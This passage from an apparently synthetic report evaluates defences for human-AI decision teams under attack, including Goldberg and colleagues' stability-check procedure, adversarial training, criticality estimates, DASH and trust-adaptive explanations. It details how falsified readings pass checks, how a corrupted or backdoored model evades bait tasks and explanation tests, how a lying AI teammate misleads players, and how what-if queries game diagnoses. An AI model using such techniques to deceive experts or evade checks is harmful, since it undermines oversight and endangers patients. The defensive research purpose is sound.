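The exchange also takes time, so Goldberg and colleagues do not recommend it for urgent tasks such as driving. They add that when the model is more accurate than the expert, the first decision becomes a formality, and the expert's pride could make the final decision worse than the model's. This limits the procedure considerably, since models are most attractive where they outperform people. They also suggest that an organisation could use the stability check or the explanation step on its own.

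### How it differs from similar methods

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change a model's output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. The explanation step of the procedure also produces a counterfactual, but the expert's earlier decision determines which alternative the program has to explain. An ordinary counterfactual can point to any other output and doesn't require an earlier decision.

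Cognitive forcing interrupts people's quick, intuitive judgements so that they think more carefully. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. The participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI helped them in one of these ways:

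- They saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

These designs reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

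The version in which people chose first is the closest to bi-directional adversarial explainability, because in both the person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion. But in Buçinca's version that suggestion is the first challenge to the person's answer, while in the procedure by Goldberg and colleagues the program first questions a specific reading behind the answer. This step may encourage more careful thought, but it also adds to the person's burden. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

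An AI devil's advocate is a program that argues against an answer favoured by a person, a group or another AI system. It is designed to object, so it can argue even against a decision that is clearly right. The intermediary program questions the expert only when the model's decision differs from the expert's, either at the entered readings or somewhere within their error bounds. If the physician's patient had a temperature of 102 °F and a grade 4 headache, the score would be 2.5, and no error within the bounds could change the diagnosis. The intermediary would therefore not question the physician, whereas a devil's advocate would still argue for a cold.

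In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) use the mathematics of adversarial inputs to explain what an image classifier has learned. Their term "adversarial explanation" is the one most easily confused with the adversarial explanation attack, but the two are unrelated.

Bi-directional adversarial explainability first trains a network to resist small alterations to an image, then computes a larger alteration that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. In a network trained this way, the larger alteration tends to add or remove features that a person can recognise, whereas in an ordinary network it often looks like meaningless noise. For a chest X-ray with a suspicious lump, the method can produce one version that the network would classify as healthy and another in which the lump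 is more pronounced. A radiologist can compare both with the original to see what the network was responding to. In another example, the altered picture suggested that the network had failed to recognise a tabby cat because its stripes and whiskers had too little contrast.

Both methods search for changes that would alter the model's decision. But Woods and colleagues' method explains only the model. It works the same way whether or not a radiologist has made a diagnosis, so it doesn't test the radiologist's judgement.

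## Whether the bi-directional procedure protects against an attacker

Goldberg and colleagues report three studies in support of their procedure. In one, students named the band behind a song. Another describes a medical system in long use, and the third pairs two question-answering programs. None included an attacker or compared all seven steps with ordinary advice. The case for the procedure as a defence therefore rests on these partial tests, experiments with similar arrangements, and reasoning about what each step would do under attack.

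### The song experiments

College students heard ten-second fragments of pop songs and picked the band from four options. They then saw a machine's choice and gave a final answer. They knew the machine made mistakes but not how many. The researchers fixed its accuracy in advance, for example at 75% in one session and 90% in another.

When students disagreed with the machine, they sometimes switched to a third band that neither had initially chosen. They did this in 45 (6.6%) of the cases where the machine was wrong and 31 (1.5%) of those where it was right. The third answer was correct in 40 of those 45 cases. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a conflict with the machine can improve the final decision.

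The gap between 6.6% and 1.5% arises partly because people disagree with a wrong machine much more often than with a right one. Suppose students first answer correctly 65.6% of the time, as two later groups did, and their errors are independent of the machine's. They would then disagree with a wrong machine about 89% of the time and with a right one about 34% of the time. Third answers would follow 7.5% of disagreements with a wrong machine and 4.4% of those with a right one. The benefit is also rare, with 40 correct third answers in roughly 2,700 cases. Many team decisions, such as whether to refer a patient, have only two possible answers, so a third answer is impossible.

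Another experiment tested whether it matters if the person or the machine answers first. Two groups of 21 students each tried to identify 12 songs, half of them after seeing the machine's answer and half before. The machine was right 66.7% of the time. Students reached 79.8% accuracy when they answered first and 77.8% when the machine did (*p* = 0.351). If every student answered every song, they gave 201 correct answers out of 252 when they went first and 196 out of 252 when the machine did. This difference of five answers is consistent with answering first having a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

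The last experiment measured learning. In two weekly tests, 16 students answered before seeing the machine's choice and 26 answered after seeing it. Both groups received the correct answers after each test. On a third test with the same 24 songs, the students who had answered first scored 84.4% and the others 78.1% (*p* = 0.015).

This is the strongest result in the paper, but it concerns keeping expertise rather than resisting bad advice. The *p*-value is also probably too low, because it roughly matches what one gets by treating all 1,008 answers as independent, although they came from only 42 students. A correlation of just 0.05 between answers by the same student would raise the *p*-value to about 0.09.

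### Dinar-2 and the question-answering programs

Physicians at a children's air-ambulance centre in Yekaterinburg, Russia, use a system called Dinar-2 to triage emergency calls from regional hospitals. It helps them assign the illness to one of eight classes, judge its severity and decide where to treat the child. The centre introduced it in 1989, and 39 emergency centres in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus soon adopted it. In 2017 it helped assess 537 cases. In 131 of them (24%), remote consultation was enough, so the centre didn't have to send an air ambulance.

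Much of what a regional doctor reports over the phone is subjective. According to Goldberg and colleagues, "conscious and subconscious biases" made patients appear more or less ill than they were. Dinar-2 therefore gives every subjective reading a margin of error and varies the readings within that margin. If its diagnosis then stops matching the physician's, it starts asking questions.

A doctor who consciously exaggerates is the closest thing to an attacker in any of the three studies, much like the doctor in the earlier example who inflates a severity score to get a patient transferred. But the paper gives no figures on how often the questions exposed an exaggeration or changed a diagnosis. The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 131 flights an ordinary phone consultation would have avoided. Goldberg and colleagues treat the system's long history as confirmation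 that the approach works, but it is better evidence that physicians will put up with the questions.

In the question-answering study, a neural network extracted an answer from a text, and a second program checked it by analysing grammar and meaning. The checker put the answer back into the question, compared the result with the text, and looked for a different answer if the match was poor. The network was right in almost 90% of cases, and the checker improved its performance by at least 4%. If that means percentage points, the checker removed about 40% of the errors. The result suggests that a program built on different principles can catch mistakes a network makes when no one is attacking it, but it is not evidence about a person's first decision or about questioning a person.

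| Part of the procedure | Songs | Dinar-2 | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides first | Compared with machine first | In use, no comparison | Not tested |
| Person marks the decisive features | Not tested | No results | Not tested |
| Stability check and questions | Not tested | In use, no comparison | Not tested |
| Explanation of the disagreement | Not tested | No results | Not tested |
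| What-if questions | Not tested | No results | Not tested |

Goldberg and colleagues say their experiments do not prove the value of an initial decision. They want further tests with different experts, especially people with a direct or administrative interest in the right decision.

### Evidence from other human-first experiments

In a human-first protocol, the person commits to an answer before seeing the model's. Most experiments use this order only for measurement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, compares people's first and final answers to calculate how much they relied on the AI. Such experiments can't show whether the order itself protects anyone, because they have no group that saw the advice first.

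Buçinca and colleagues did include a group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion in their experiment with meals, as one of three cognitive forcing designs. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates when the AI was wrong.

| Group | Found the right ingredient | Followed the wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation straight away | 8% | 64% |
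| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs did not significantly change accuracy (57% against 56%). The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the improvement cannot be attributed to answering first in particular.

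More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations (*n* = 373), particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Adjust for Trust*, a ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced inappropriate reliance when users' trust was above 8 out of 10, but a ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low. Slowing people down may therefore help against attacks that make them accept bad advice but do little against those that make them reject good advice.

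The most relevant trial for expert users is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing its opinion first or giving their own first.

| | AI first | Physician first | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall diagnostic score | 85% | 82% | Not significant (*p* = 0.22) |
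| Final diagnosis and next steps | 8.9% better | | *p* = 0.026 |
| Time per case | 631 s | 688 s | Not significant (*p* = 0.11) |
| Time per case, excluding six physicians who broke the instructions | 631 s | 723 s | *p* = 0.016 |

Physicians who used only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. Answering first therefore did not improve decisions here and may have made the most important ones worse. It also took up to 92 seconds longer per case, or up to 46 minutes a day for someone with 30 similar cases. These results fit Goldberg and colleagues' warning that their procedure is a poor choice when the model is better than the expert. They don't show which order is safer under attack, because the AI's advice was mostly good and nobody tampered with it.

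The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it was shown them first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer did not always prevent this. Answering first may therefore keep an expert from copying the AI, but the AI may still copy the expert, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

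### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tests a simpler way of keeping the judgements independent. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this arrangement outperformed the usual one, in which the AI advises a person.

Berger's comparison had no attacker, but the worked example from the start of the report illustrates what one could do. Each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent. A team that follows 80% of the model's advice is right in 86% of cases, and a team that uses the tie-breaker is right in 87%. If an attacker cuts the model's accuracy to 60%, the advised team falls to 62%, but the team with the tie-breaker falls only to 74%. On cases where the model is always wrong,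 the advised team is right 14% of the time and the team with the tie-breaker 49%.

The second person has to step in for 34% of cases normally and 46% under the attack, so the extra work is considerable. The team would also see the rise in disagreements as a warning. All of this depends on both people seeing genuine evidence, because a forged scan would mislead them both.

### Two attacks on people who had already answered

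Participants in two of the attack experiments described earlier also answered before they saw the AI's answer. In the bird experiment, Lu and colleagues asked for an independent prediction on every picture. Attacks on pictures that people found easy still reduced later agreement with the classifier more than attacks on random pictures. In the trivia game, Musaffar and colleagues had each player answer alone and rate their confidence before the assistant's answer appeared. The teams' scores still fell, and the drop was significant under the attacker that used a neural network.

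Having people answer before they saw the AI's answer was therefore not enough to stop these attacks. It may still have reduced the damage, but neither experiment tested this, because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

Answering first might even help an attacker who wants to destroy trust. Lu and colleagues chose easy pictures because earlier research had found that people who feel sure of their own answer judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Someone who has already answered "gull" can compare that answer with the machine's "sparrow", whereas someone who sees "sparrow" first might hesitate.

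In the trivia game, the players' first answers also helped the attacker, because they showed when it could lie by agreeing with the team's best player. Bi-directional adversarial explainability collects even more information before the model's answer appears, including the expert's decision and the features it was based on. The song and trivia experiments did not test the procedure's questioning steps, so for now the steps' value against an attacker can only be judged by analysis.

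### False readings that pass the stability check

The invented flu model shows what happens when an attacker changes a reading before the expert sees it. The model recommends a flu diagnosis when its score is above 0. The patient has a grade 3 headache and a true temperature of 99.6 °F. The error bounds are still 0.4 °F and one headache grade.

| Temperature entered (°F) | Score | Lowest score within the error bounds | Result if the physician diagnoses flu |
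| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.6 (true) | −0.4 | −1.3 | Model says cold, program asks questions |
| 100.6 (false) | 0.6 | −0.3 | Model says flu, program asks questions |
| 101.6 (false) | 1.6 | 0.7 | Model says flu, no questions |

With a false temperature reading of 101.6 °F, the physician, the model and the stability check all point to flu. The check misses the error because it only tests whether a small error could change the decision, and this one is five times as large as the thermometer's. Having the physician answer first doesn't help either, because the physician's diagnosis relies on the false temperature.

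The check does force the attacker to falsify the temperature by more. Without it, any reading above 100.0 °F makes the model recommend a diagnosis of flu. To avoid questions, the attacker has to enter a reading above 100.9 °F.

An attacker's false reading may trigger the check and still go undetected. If the false reading is a temperature of 100.6 °F, the 2021 version of the procedure prompts the physician to check only the headache. The physician confirms that the headache is grade 3, and the false temperature goes uncorrected. The 2019 version would prompt the physician to check both readings, so it is more likely to catch the false one.

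An insider could disable the check without changing the patient's data. If someone sets the thermometer's error to 0.1 °F and the error for the headache to zero, a diagnosis based on 100.6 °F counts as stable and the program gives no warning. The error bounds and the experts' cut-points therefore need as much protection as the model.

The procedure protects better when the attacker changes only the copy of the data that the model reads. A physician who entered 99.6 °F and diagnosed a cold would learn that the model diagnosed flu based on a temperature of 101.6 °F, which she would know she had never entered. This works because a temperature has a name and a value that she can recognise. An image classifier reads thousands of pixels, and the procedure as described provides no way to ask an expert about a faint pattern spread across them.

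### A corrupted model that chooses the questions

The intermediary program contains no medical knowledge and relies on the team's model to find suspicious readings, so an attacker who controls the model also controls the questions.

Suppose a patient really has a temperature of 101.6 °F, a grade 3 headache and flu. The unaltered model would give a stable diagnosis, so the program would ask no questions. The attacker adds a rule that the answer is always "cold" if the headache is below grade 3. The model still diagnoses flu from the readings the physician enters, so nothing looks wrong. But the stability check now finds that a headache one grade lower would change the diagnosis, and the program asks the physician to confirm the headache grade.

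If she asks the patient again and settles on grade 2, the model changes its recommendation to a cold, and the program explains that flu would require a headache of grade 3. The question, the recommendation and the explanation support one another because they all come from the same false rule. Trying a what-if question will show her that the explanation describes the model accurately, but not whether the model is right about flu.

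The physician might resist the attack more easily if the model gave its answer, "cold", at the start. Delaying a corrupted model's answer gives the attacker up to three chances to unsettle her with questions that look neutral.

A corrupted model could also stop the program from raising a warning. The stability check sends many nearly identical cases in quick succession, and a model could learn to recognise this pattern, much as the rigged models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* recognised the test cases of explanation programs. It would then give the same answer to every variation, making a fragile decision look stable.

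### Persuasion, lost trust and lying teammates

The procedure's explanations give an attacker less room to mislead the expert than free prose does. An explanation such as "Flu would require 101.1 °F" is short, and the expert can check it against the model by changing the temperature. But this protection disappears if a developer has a language model write the explanations, or if an attacker takes over the software that displays them. Most users in *When AI Persuades* relied on the explanation when they judged an answer, so a more persuasive explanation could also sway an expert who has come to trust the program's short, numerical ones.

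The procedure might backfire in the short run against attacks on trust. If the attacker makes the model fail on an obvious case, the physician is right and sure of herself. The program still questions her up to three times, then shows her an answer that is plainly wrong. She loses more time than she would with an ordinary system and has more reason to stop using this one.

In the long run, the procedure could make the loss of trust less harmful by keeping experts in practice. In the earlier example, a team that follows only 20% of a good model's advice is right in 74% of cases, because the person working alone is still right 70% of the time. If years of depending on the model had cut the person's accuracy to 60%, the team's accuracy would fall to 66%. The song experiment on learning offers some support for this benefit, though students memorising bands is very different from physicians keeping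 their skills over a career.

Goldberg and colleagues designed the procedure for one expert and one model. In a larger group, it could make a hostile teammate more effective. If the lying assistant from the trivia game took the model's place, the program would question only the players who disagreed with the assistant, so the two who were right would have to defend themselves and the one who was wrong would not.

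### What-if questions in the hands of a dishonest user

The what-if step is designed for an expert who wants the right answer. A physician who wants a diagnosis of flu on record, perhaps to justify a prescription, can use the same step to find the smallest false change to the input that produces that diagnosis.

The patient again has a temperature of 99.6 °F and a grade 3 headache, which the model classifies as a cold. The physician can find the lowest temperature that the model classifies as flu, to a tenth of a degree, by repeatedly halving the range between 99.6 °F and 101.6 °F, which takes at most five what-if questions. She may not need to ask any, because if she gives flu as her own diagnosis, the explanation step shows her that flu would require 100.1 °F.

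She also learns from a what-if question that raising the headache to grade 4 would be enough. A false headache grade is harder to catch than a false temperature, because nobody else can measure a headache. People who want to game a hidden rule usually have to work it out from past cases, but here the program gives them the rule for the case in front of them.

The stability check would flag the new diagnosis as unstable, but it only prompts the physician to reconsider. She can confirm the false headache grade, keep her diagnosis and finish with a record in which she and the model agree.

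### Changes that could close these gaps

The best protection against false readings is to have someone else repeat the measurement with a different instrument. If each thermometer can be off by 0.4 °F, two genuine readings can differ by at most 0.8 °F. In the example, a false temperature has to exceed 100.9 °F to pass the program's stability check without being questioned. The second reading would expose any such temperature, because a false temperature above 100.8 °F always fails the comparison.

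The team would have to repeat measurements for stable decisions too, because those are the ones an attacker aims for. To save time, it could remeasure a random sample of patients. A 10% sample gives an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 false temperatures. Headaches and other symptoms that only the patient can report can't be remeasured, although a colleague could ask the patient about them independently.

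A separate checking model would stop a corrupted model from choosing the questions. Its developers should fit it to different data and preferably build it differently, so that the same attack is less likely to work on both models. The question-answering study suggests such a check can find errors that no attacker caused. The check would not detect a false temperature, because both models would receive the same false value.

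The intermediary could also record the model's recommendation before the expert enters a decision, and show it only at the usual step. This would prevent the model from copying the expert, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Everett and colleagues, or tailoring a false recommendation to what the expert had said. It takes almost no extra effort, but it protects only the recommendation, not the answers the model gives during the stability check.

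Limiting what-if questions would help less than it seems to. Three questions are enough to find the lowest useful temperature to within 0.3 °F, and a user can spread the search over several patients. Strict limits would also remove the step's value for honest experts, who may need several attempts to find the reading that matters. A better rule would lock the readings before the model's answer appears and require a second person to approve any later correction. That person could then see from the log of what-if questions whether the physician reported a worse headache just after learning that this would change the model's answer.

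### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test the procedure by giving people cases with known answers in one of four arrangements:

- The model's advice comes first.
- The person answers, then sees the advice.
- The person answers, reconsiders one randomly chosen reading, then sees the advice.
- The person goes through the full procedure.

Any question gives people more time to think, so without the random question, researchers could mistake the benefit of a pause for the benefit of the stability check.

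The experiment would test each arrangement under three conditions: no attack, false readings, and a corrupted model. The attackers should know how the procedure works and what its error bounds are, since a defence can look strong against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. The main outcomes would be how often people accept wrong advice, how often they reject correct advice, and how long they take to decide.

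A trial with about 37 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting whether the procedure reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48%, the difference that Buçinca and colleagues found. This assumes six attacked cases per person and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person. All twelve groups would need about 440 people, more than six times as many as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The first trial could use lay people who learn a simple diagnostic rule, and a smaller one could then test the most promising arrangement on physicians.

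Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that the design of such experiments can itself bias participants and change the size of the measured effect. If half of the cases were attacked, for example, participants would soon become more suspicious than physicians are in practice. Researchers should therefore keep attacks rare by showing each participant many ordinary cases, and test the arrangements both with and without feedback on the right answer.

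The full procedure would count as a defence if people using it accepted wrong advice less often than in the other three arrangements and rejected correct advice no more often. If the random question worked as well as the full procedure, teams could leave out the stability check and the work of setting its cut-points. If people facing a corrupted model did worse with the full procedure than when they simply answered first, the program's questions would be helping the attacker.

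## Other defences tested on teams under attack

A team can also harden the model, check its members for signs of compromise, or change how people receive advice. Researchers have tested hardening and compromise checks against attackers, but mostly without human participants. The studies below that changed how people receive advice had human participants but no attacker.

### Training the model on attacks

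Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by attacking it while it learns:

1. Take a batch of training examples with known answers.
2. For each example, use projected gradient descent to find the alteration within the bound *ε* that does the most damage to the current model.
3. Adjust the model so that it answers the altered examples correctly.
4. Repeat with new alterations, because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer be the worst.

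With *θ* for the model's weights, the developer is trying to solve

min over *θ* of E[ max over |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

The linear referral model from earlier had the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.6. With *ε* = 0.1, an attacker could lower this by 0.35, which was enough to deny a referral to a patient who scored 0.30. Suppose adversarial training produces the score 1.2*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂ + 0.4*x*₃ − 0.4 instead. The same patient now scores 0.24, but the attacker can lower the score by only 0.20, so the model still advises referral.

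The change can make the model worse for other patients. For example, a patient with measurements of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.40 needs no referral. The old model scored them −0.05, but the new one scores them 0.08 and so refers them.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind and size of alteration used in training. An attacker with *ε* = 0.2 could still defeat the new referral model. The method also does nothing about forged evidence, rewritten explanations or a lying teammate.

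A fair test of a hardened model has to let the attacker compute new alterations against it. Go programs that had learned to resist known attacks, for example, still lost to newly trained adversaries.

### Calling in a human at critical moments

*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) combines a hardened model with a way to decide when the model needs human help. It extends adversarial explanations, a 2019 method for image classifiers, to agents that learn by trial and error. The published examples all come from Beamrider, an Atari game in which a ship dodges obstacles and shoots enemies.

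One defence trained the agent with a penalty instead of altered images. Each training step picked one of the agent's outputs at random, computed how fast that output would change as the input changed, and penalised fast changes. An attacker then needs a larger alteration to the input to change the agent's action.

To change the hardened agent's behaviour by a given amount, an attacker had to make an alteration 1.81 times as large as for an ordinary agent. An attacker who can make alterations that large can still achieve the same effect. The hardened agent performed only slightly worse, averaging 9,135 points per game compared with 9,274 for the ordinary one.

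The true protection may also be smaller than it appears. A network can satisfy this kind of penalty if its output changes slowly near its training images but sharply a little further away, where a simple gradient search might not reach. The researchers left a fuller measurement of robustness for later work.

The same search produces explanations. In one scene, an obstacle approaches from the left and the agent prefers to move right. The search makes it prefer left by erasing the obstacle, which suggests that the agent is responding to the obstacle, as it should. In another scene, the search makes the agent favour left even more by changing the sector number on the screen. This would alert a user that the agent's choice depends, oddly, on the sector number, but an attacker could learn the same thing.

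To decide when a human should step in, the researchers estimate criticality, the reward that the agent can expect to lose if it makes a certain number of mistakes. They measure it by running the game normally from a given moment, then rerunning it with the agent's next *n* actions replaced by random ones. The average fall in reward is the true criticality. This is too slow to do during play, so they use a quick approximation:

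proxy criticality = expected reward after the best action − expected reward after the worst action.

The researchers use many recorded games to work out how the proxy relates to the true loss, and they store the result as a table of safety margins. A safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before there is a reasonable chance of losing more than the user will accept. In a quiet scene, the proxy was 2.95, and a margin of four actions meant accepting a loss of up to 101 points. When an obstacle approached from the right, the proxy was 28.7, and the same margin meant accepting a loss of up to 326 points.

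In the group's earlier work on Beamrider, checking only the 5% of moments with the lowest safety margins could have prevented 47% of the agent's losses. This could save a supervisor a lot of time, but only if they know what to do at those moments.

These estimates would be less reliable under attack, because safety margins are based on random mistakes. If one of nine possible actions is disastrous, four random actions will include it about 38% of the time, but an attacker will try to cause it every time. The proxy also comes from the network under attack, so the attacker could look for an alteration that both changes the agent's action and makes the moment seem unimportant, in which case nobody would call the human.

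The proxy formula comes from a 2017 paper on tactics for attacking such agents. It can help an attacker choose when to strike as well as help a defender choose when to watch. Woods, Grushin and colleagues did not test the criticality estimates under attack and left trials with people for future work.

### Finding and replacing a compromised member

*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who takes over a team member. In its simulated surveillance mission, ground vehicles photograph objects and an AI agent classifies them. A human analyst helps when the AI is unsure, and a command centre assigns the work. The members share a mental model, which is a common picture of the task, each member's role and how far the others can trust them.

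The command centre lowers a member's trust score when its results conflict with those of other members. A conflict can lower the scores of honest members too, so the centre also tests members with bait tasks, which look like ordinary work but have answers that the centre already knows. If a member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

The researchers compared this system with three simpler ones, running 100 simulations of each. In the standard setting, an attack succeeded 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. They varied the attack rate from 0 to the maximum of 1.0. In a separate test, they held the attack rate at 0.4 and raised the chances of success to as much as 60%, 40% and 20%. The table shows approximate results for the hardest setting in that test.

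| Scheme | Shared picture | Trust scores and repairs | Bait tasks | Missions completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DASH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 80% |
| No bait tasks | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Repairs only | No | Yes | No | 20% |
| Baseline | No | No | No | 10% |

The paper's abstract reports about 80% mission success "under high attack rates", eight times the baseline. This fits the table here better than it fits the test with the highest attack rate. For that test, the results section gives about 70% for DASH and less than 10% for the baseline, while the conclusion gives about 60%, a sixfold improvement. The ranking of the schemes is more reliable than any of these figures.

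The baseline is also easy to beat, because nobody ever repairs or replaces a compromised member. The gap between 60% and over 80% is more informative, since those two schemes differ only in the bait tasks. The gap between 20% and 60% is harder to interpret, because the repairs-only scheme lacks the shared picture and its AI also never asks the analyst for help.

No real analyst took part, and real people make honest mistakes. An analyst who classifies 90% of images correctly would have a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten bait tasks. A team that replaced people after one failure would soon lose good analysts, and the others might resent the tests. The image data is also questionable, because Wan and colleagues trained the AI on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with no categories for people or trees, although the AI has to recognise both in the mission.

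A member who behaves badly only in rare circumstances would be harder to catch. For instance, a model with a backdoor gives wrong answers only when the input contains a particular trigger, so it would normally pass a bait task that lacks the trigger. The lying trivia assistant would also pass whenever it answered truthfully. DASH also assumes that the command centre is secure. An attacker who controlled it could have honest members replaced.

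Even in the simulation, DASH protected some parts of the team much better than others. In the hardest setting, about 65% of its vehicles were compromised, compared with about 10% of its AI agents and under 2% of its analysts. The team could apparently complete most missions with many compromised vehicles, as long as the members who judged the pictures remained uncompromised. However, DASH's operating cost was about 50% higher than that of the other schemes.

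### Explanations that respond to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, tests a way to correct people who trust an AI too much or too little. Each participant solved 30 problems. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its next answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be wrong.

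Thirty lay people per condition answered science questions, and 20 doctors per condition diagnosed written cases. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time. Without any adjustment, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

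| When trust was | Added explanation | Fall in inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Supporting | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| High | Counter-explanation | 19–36% | 8–20% |

Inappropriate reliance here is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. The largest gains, 38% and 20%, apply only when the user's trust was very low or very high and the user had initially disagreed with the AI. Across all disagreements, the gains were smaller. Always showing explanations helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' diagnoses worse.

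The idea also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. When trust was low, supporting explanations cut the share of correct answers that people rejected from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 56.4% to 42.4%.

An attacker who controls the explanations could reverse this by supporting wrong answers and arguing against right ones. The trust ratings would help the attacker, because they show when a user is most likely to accept a false answer or reject a true one. Lu's planner had to infer trust from behaviour, but in this system users rate their trust directly. *Adjust for Trust* warns that others could misuse models of user trust to manipulate people.

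The defence could also backfire if the attacker corrupted only the advice. The system doesn't detect whether low trust is deserved. If an attack makes the AI fail several times, users rightly become suspicious, and the system responds by presenting arguments for its next wrong answer.

For example, suppose supporting explanations make distrustful users accept 21 percentage points more of the AI's right answers, as they did with Llama, and 10 points more of its wrong ones. On questions with two options, the explanations then help only if the AI is right in at least a third of its disagreements with the user. The lay people were right 67% of the time on their own. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the explanations would do harm when the AI's accuracy was below about 50%.

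*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the same danger in a different design. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, giving people more detailed advice and explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed the AI more often but did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. If this increase was the same for right and wrong advice, the five-point gain would become a five-point loss with an AI that was right only 25% of the time.

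A safer version would respond to evidence about the model as well as to the user's trust. For example, it could stop giving supporting explanations when the model's recent accuracy drops. It would still need to measure trust, which is difficult without asking the user. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods for estimating trust from users' interactions with the AI, and the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with users' trust ratings (0.25 to 0.51).

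### A second opinion

A second adviser can warn people about bad advice from the first. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this with Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The workers saw the answers of an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews. Some also saw the answers of another worker, chosen for agreeing with the AI often, about half the time or rarely.

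In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers' regression results can be converted into acceptance rates for a typical person and review:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion disagrees with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | 87% | 67–73% |
| AI is wrong | 79% | 49–59% |

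When a second adviser disagreed with the AI, people were less likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The fall was somewhat larger when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. An attack that made the AI wrong more often would make a second opinion more useful, if the second adviser remained reliable.

The adviser's quality matters because people seemed to give it little weight. The workers who rarely agreed with the AI matched it on only 30% of reviews, so they were right on at most 55%. Their objections still reduced acceptance of the AI's correct answers from 87% to 73%. A hostile second adviser could probably turn people away from a good model in the same way.

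A second experiment, with 516 people, found no significant difference between opinions labelled as human and opinions labelled as coming from another AI. In a third, some of the 336 participants could request an opinion when they wanted one. This option still reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance overall. Among people who requested opinions, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. These people chose to ask, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

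A second answer from the same model is less useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a 2026 experiment in which people saw a model's two best answers. Seeing both answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right (*p* = 0.006), but the 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong was not significant (*p* = 0.213). People adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

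Taking advice from several separate models can help, though it may also create pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or speed-dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three AIs than with one. For incomes, their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

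The table shows how often people with three AIs kept a correct first answer when most or all of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

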